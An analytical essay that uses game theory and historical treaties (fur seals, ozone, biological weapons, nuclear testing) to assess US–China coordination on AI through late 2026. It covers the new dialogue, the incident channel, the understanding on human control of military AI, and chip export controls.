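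| Nuclear tests, 1985 | New weapons for the United States | Soviet first move, renewed several times | No matching halt; talks resumed later |

Nixon and Bush both moved first when they were willing to give up the weapons even if nobody followed. This makes their success hard to interpret. A government is most likely to lead when it loses little by doing so, and its rival may lose little through restraint for the same reasons. These shared circumstances could account for much of the coordination that seems to result from the first move.

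The seal and ozone agreements faced a different problem, because some states would have lost by joining on the original terms. Announcements would not have helped, so members had to change the payoffs, which they did by combining rewards for joining with penalties for staying out. Barrett (2005), in *Environment and Statecraft*, likewise concludes from more than 300 treaties that a treaty has to make it worthwhile for states to behave differently, not just require it.

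The order of the devices also mattered in the seal and ozone cases. In the seal case, payment succeeded in 1911 after a conditional commitment had failed. Under the Montreal Protocol, early members could penalise outsiders before they offered money to poorer outsiders. A large fund at the start might have attracted more countries sooner, but rich countries would have had to pay for it before knowing who would join.

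Five chosen cases can't establish how often any device works. Three of them are famous partly because they worked, whereas Times Higher Education's *Prisoners to me, me, me* (2003) reports Barrett's judgement that most agreements on shared natural resources do no better than what would have happened anyway. If governments had tried side payments in twenty treaties and succeeded in three, someone who studied only the fur seal agreement would learn nothing about the seventeen failures.

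The cases also can't isolate the effect of a single device, because each agreement used several while costs, leaders and relations between the states were changing. Which game the states were playing is also partly a guess. Inferring that the United States placed little value on biological weapons because it gave them up assumes part of what the case is supposed to show. The records of Nixon's review provide independent evidence of American motives, but there is much less such evidence for the Soviet side.

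### How AI differs

AI is a relatively easy case in one respect, because an agreement could begin with two leading powers, whereas protecting the ozone layer took well over a hundred countries. Barrett notes that cooperation is easier in small groups whose members deal with one another often.

The military stakes make an agreement on AI much harder to reach. Seals and CFCs had almost no military importance, and the United States gave up biological weapons after concluding that it didn't need them. The 1991 cuts to tactical nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, because Bush's defence secretary, Dick Cheney, still thought some of these weapons were essential for reassuring allies, but Bush had decided otherwise. If either government believes that advanced AI could decide a future war, its position is more like Reagan's in 1985, and it might not reciprocate even if its rival held back for 19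 months, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear testing.

Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps are more likely to succeed once the development or production of a weapon has levelled off. AI development hasn't levelled off, and states at different stages will disagree about when to stop. Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. A Chinese leader could raise the same objection if the United States proposed a pause while it was ahead.

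AI development also moves too fast for some of the older timetables. Eighteen years passed between the seal arbitration and the treaty that worked. The Biological Weapons Convention took about two and a half years from Nixon's speech to signature, and AI companies can replace their best models several times in that period. In the 1991 exchange, governments moved within days, but they were retiring weapons they already understood and increasingly didn't want.

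Private companies did much of what the seal and ozone treaties restricted, so an AI agreement would not be the first to restrict private companies. Governments regulated sealers through their ports and chemical companies through trade. They might be able to regulate AI developers through advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while an AI company that stopped developing its most powerful systems might have nothing comparable to sell, and so would have more reason to lobby against the agreement. A government that restricted only its own companies would also risk helping their foreign competitors, as the United States did in 1897 when it restricted American sealers and left foreign sealers with less competition.

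The older agreements had something to measure. Officials could count seals and set a trigger at 100,000. Scientists could track the ozone layer. They didn't fully understand the danger in 1987, but the Montreal Protocol gave governments a procedure for tightening the limits as the evidence improved. An AI agreement could copy that procedure and start with modest limits. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as a sign of growing danger, and two governments with different estimates of the risk might draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

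## Which devices have states used on AI so far?

Up to early December 2026, governments had mostly relied on communication. The United States and China started a dialogue on AI, agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the United States, agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. These steps are not legally binding and do not limit the AI systems either country may build. There is no public evidence that either government has given the other anything in return for restraint on AI.

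### Summits and statements before 2026

In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. A shared view of the danger can help turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the declaration did not require governments to change anything. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the most specific promises came from companies, sixteen of which pledged to publish plans for managing severe risks.

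At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments could no longer agree on a general statement. China signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill the industry. That July, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, days after the White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*.

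A global body could do jobs that two rivals can't easily do themselves, such as holding deposits or judging whether each side has complied. But Washington would hardly accept a monitor that China had founded and hosted. China has meanwhile built its own ties, forming AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026). It also courts other countries with open-source AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). These benefits could win China friends, but models that anyone can download would make a poor side payment for restraint, because China couldn't take them back from a country that broke an agreement.

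The United States and China, the two leading powers, had also begun talking directly. In May 2024, their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI's risks and governance. China offered to help form global standards and objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for caution in developing military AI. Both governments included these points in their accounts of the meeting, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*.

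The nuclear statement was probably easy to make because each government has good reason to keep humans in control whatever the other does. In the earlier model that weighed danger against advantage, suppose a state gains 3 from the speed of letting a machine make the launch decision, and loses 3 if it is slower than its rival. Suppose also that each automated arsenal adds a 1% chance of an accidental war in which both states lose 1,000, which is an expected loss of 10 for each. Neither state would then automate, even if its rival did. This is the harmony case, where no trust is needed, so a state's keeping the promise is little evidence that it would accept limits that left it worse off.

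### The dialogue and incident channel

Little more cooperation followed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". This is a promising subject for two rivals because keeping a model from terrorists doesn't put either country at a disadvantage to the other.

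Trade officials from the two countries worked on the details in September, when they met the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers and a way to flag incidents that threatened national security. Roytburg's article calls these talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had already met in Geneva for AI talks in 2024.

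After the visit, each government published a list of results. The table compares the AI parts of the two lists. The US entries come from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), and the Chinese entries come from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

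| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of an agreed term |

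The two accounts match on substance, which at least shows that both sides thought they had accepted the same thing. They differ on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and he claimed that Xi liked the new term too. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*.

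The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but researchers usually reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. States could therefore later disagree about whether a promise to limit superintelligence covers every chatbot or only machines that nobody has built yet.

#### Did the November round take place?

The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

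Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so both governments may count that as the promised exchange. It is unclear whether officials also held separate talks or compared testing methods. This matters because the leaders also had trade and nuclear weapons to discuss in their hour together, which left little time for the technical evidence that might change either government's view of the danger.

#### A channel without known rules

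When the White House announced the incident channel, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would report. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government has published a reporting threshold, a deadline or a list of what a report must include.

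Without such rules, states can exchange messages through the channel but can hardly use it to build a reputation. Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese power station and Washington reports it three weeks later. If the two sides had agreed on a 48-hour deadline, Beijing would know that Washington had broken a promise. Without one, Beijing can't tell whether the delay was a breach, a bureaucratic mix-up or a different view of what counts as serious. It would find it just as hard to interpret Washington's silence if no report came at all.

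The countries' older hotlines give another reason for caution. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it only in November 2023, and they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A government may cut contact to show its anger just when an accident is most likely to look like an attack.

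The Chinese list of September results also included a promise to complete a military memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid miscalculation. The Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. Nothing published so far includes a promise by both sides to keep the crisis channel open during a dispute. If the memorandum included one, keeping the channel open in the next crisis over Taiwan would be real evidence of good faith.

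### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

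The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a different emphasis, reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep the technology under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's appeal to work together applies to all AI, not just military systems, but it doesn't describe a rule that he and Trump had accepted. The two accounts are compatible, but the evidence for an agreement is weaker than in 2024, when both governments published the same commitment.

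Bessent's summary also contains two rules. Requiring human involvement in *any* military decision would bar a missile defence system from firing on its own at an incoming missile, while a ban that covers only *major* actions would allow it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each decision, but perhaps too briefly to judge it.

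Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gave VOA a similar warning. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

#### Why this promise is harder to keep than the nuclear one

Liao also says that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. Speed matters more in a battle than in the decision to start a nuclear war, and a mistake usually does less harm, so the incentives are different. Suppose that each state that automates its battlefield decisions adds a 10% chance of an accident that lowers both states' payoffs by 20, an expected loss of 2 for each. Apart from accidents, a state gains 1 if it alone automates and loses 10 if only the other does. Each state would keep its officers in charge if it were sure the other would too. But the trust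 threshold is 8/9, or about 89%, so this is a stag hunt in which a small doubt is enough for both to automate.

Neither state could easily remove that doubt. An aircraft looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Suppose one state is 60% confident that the other is an assurance type, and that an opportunist would break the rule 70% of the time. If outsiders notice one breach in ten, seeing no breach raises that confidence to only 62%.

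Both countries also continue to develop autonomous weapons. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Such a command could keep people in charge of major attacks, so it doesn't contradict what Bessent described. But it would not reassure a Chinese general who already doubted the American promise.

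#### What are the "joint guardrails"?

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Neither this phrase nor the similar "minimum guardrails" appears to have an agreed definition. The only specific rule Bessent described was the one on military decisions.

Trump's other remarks on regulating AI vary. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value.

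These statements can be consistent, since Trump may object to rules set by an international body and still accept a few that he personally negotiates with Xi. But officials in Beijing have to guess which remarks describe American policy and which are meant for voters, investors or Trump's opponents. Xi has called for human control of AI more consistently, though he may want American restraint without intending to match it.

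### Talk, records and commitments

By the definitions above, nearly everything the two governments have done on AI is talk. Some of it could become a track record if each side had a chance to break its word and others could see whether it did.

| Step | Device so far | What it costs to comply | Could the other side detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Talk | Almost nothing | No, because it requires no particular action |
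| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Talk | Little, since each side has its own reasons to comply | Probably not, since command systems are secret |
| Dialogue, 2026 | Talk, and a slight record if officials keep meeting | Officials' time | Yes, a cancelled meeting is obvious |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Talk, and a possible record once it has rules | Embarrassment and some secrets | Sometimes, if the victim has evidence of its own |
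| Understanding on military AI, 2026 | Talk | Speed in battle | Rarely, without new kinds of inspection |

The steps that would be easiest to check, such as attending meetings, require the least sacrifice. An opportunistic state would take them too, so the record so far provides little evidence of whether states are sincere. The understanding on military AI would require a larger sacrifice, but a state could probably violate it undetected. The published results include none of the more demanding tests suggested earlier, such as delaying a large training run or admitting the other side's inspectors.

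None of the five steps is a precommitment either. Trump or Xi could reverse any of them at any time without breaking a law or facing a penalty, and a later American president could ignore what Trump told Xi in private.

A statute would be firmer, because a president who wanted to hand major attacks to a machine would have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it. China could also read the text for itself. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgement in the use of military AI, but Congress has not passed them. They would bind only the United States, and China has no independent legislature that could restrain its leaders in the same way, so the bills would work best as an American first move. In the game above, if State A moved first and had to keep humans in charge, and could prove it, an assurance type in Beijing would prefer to do so too.

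Some members of Congress want to go much further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her statement is evidence that some American politicians take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence of what the government would agree to.

### Chip controls and the race to win

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, which already required a licence for sale to China. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the new interim rule increases scrutiny of exports to several other countries and restricts Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports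 that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence is still Nvidia's H200, a level below the company's best.

US export controls are better understood as an attempt to win the AI race by slowing China than as a precommitment to restraint or a side payment. They bind companies that might supply China, but they don't commit the United States to any limit on its own AI. They aren't a side payment because China can't get them lifted by limiting its own AI development.

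The controls could make coordination easier or harder. If they keep China far behind, Washington has less to fear from Chinese cheating and can more safely pause. But the further behind China is, the more a mutual pause would look to Beijing like a way to make the American lead permanent, much as the Soviet test moratorium looked to Reagan like a way to preserve a Soviet lead.

The controls may also make a later agreement harder to check. Chinese commentators argue that further restrictions will only push their companies to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Proposals to track AI chips rely on one company, TSMC, making nearly all the advanced ones. If Chinese factories eventually produced millions more, inspectors would need access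 to those factories too.

#### What the talk of winning implies

In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was that China might get ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November, he said the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". Trump has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

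Taken literally, these remarks describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which no reassurance from Beijing would persuade Washington to hold back. But they are also cheap talk. Trump has political reasons to promise victory, and a negotiator seeking concessions from China would not begin by admitting that the United States wanted to slow down. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", so he may see more danger than his slogans suggest.

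Bessent told CNBC that the AI race and the rule on military decisions were "two very different" matters, and that competition had nothing to do with requiring a human to approve major operations. In his view, the two governments can agree on military AI while competing as hard as ever on AI development. This is possible in theory, since two states can be in different games over different agreements. It also implies that progress on military AI is no sign of a coming agreement to limit AI development.

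### Has either side paid for restraint?

The United States and China did exchange benefits at the September summit. Each country offered lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, and China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The two sides also extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

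None of this counts as a side payment for AI restraint, because neither government has said it would raise tariffs or cancel coal orders if the other broke a promise on AI. Trade and AI shared a timetable and some negotiators, which is enough to explain why they appear in the same list of results.

George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that starting with an easy issue such as farm trade could build trust between the two sides. That may well improve relations, but by Downs and Jones's reasoning, neither side could learn much from the other's good record on farm trade about whether it would keep an agreement on AI.

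#### The obvious trade

China objected to American restrictions in Geneva in 2024, and in September 2026 Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He presumably had the chip controls in mind. The United States could offer access to better chips, or to rented computing power that it could cut off, in return for limits it could check.

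The Treasury and the White House's National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule, and Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the AI talks with China. The same officials could therefore link chip controls to the talks if Trump wanted them to. Instead, they tightened the controls in the week of the summit. The tightening could be the start of a harder negotiation, but Bessent said afterwards that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

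Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing advised in May that keeping chip exports out of the AI dialogue might create a better atmosphere. He may be right about the early meetings, when an argument over chips could end the talks. But excluding chips also removes from the dialogue what China most obviously wants from the United States.

The offer may also be losing value. In the earlier example, computing power worth 2 to a state lowered its trust threshold to 62.5%. If China comes to prefer its own chips, and access to American ones is worth only 0.5 to it, the threshold falls only to about 81%. Washington may therefore get less restraint in exchange for chips in a few years than it could today.

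There is no public evidence of a deal linking trade or chips to AI, though the two governments could have made one privately. Bessent's explanation that the military understanding was separate from competition also suggests that the United States gave nothing in exchange for it.

### What can the Miami summit add?

The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, are due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year there.

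The G20 summit is unlikely to produce a global agreement on AI limits. As host, the United States has cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and made innovation in AI one of three main themes, alongside deregulation and energy (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). A White House official said in September that the United States would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). If they agree, it will be harder to find an international organisation that could check compliance with a wider agreement or hold deposits for it. A channel between Washington and Beijing could still go ahead, because it needs no such organisation.

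Trade may take up much of the leaders' own meeting, because they have yet to settle the details of the tariff cuts and their truce expires less than four weeks after the summit. The most useful result they could easily achieve on AI would be a joint text that sets out what Bessent says they agreed in Shenzhen and defines a major military action. Operating rules for the incident channel would also help, because each government would have a specific promise to keep and would know when the other had broken its promise.
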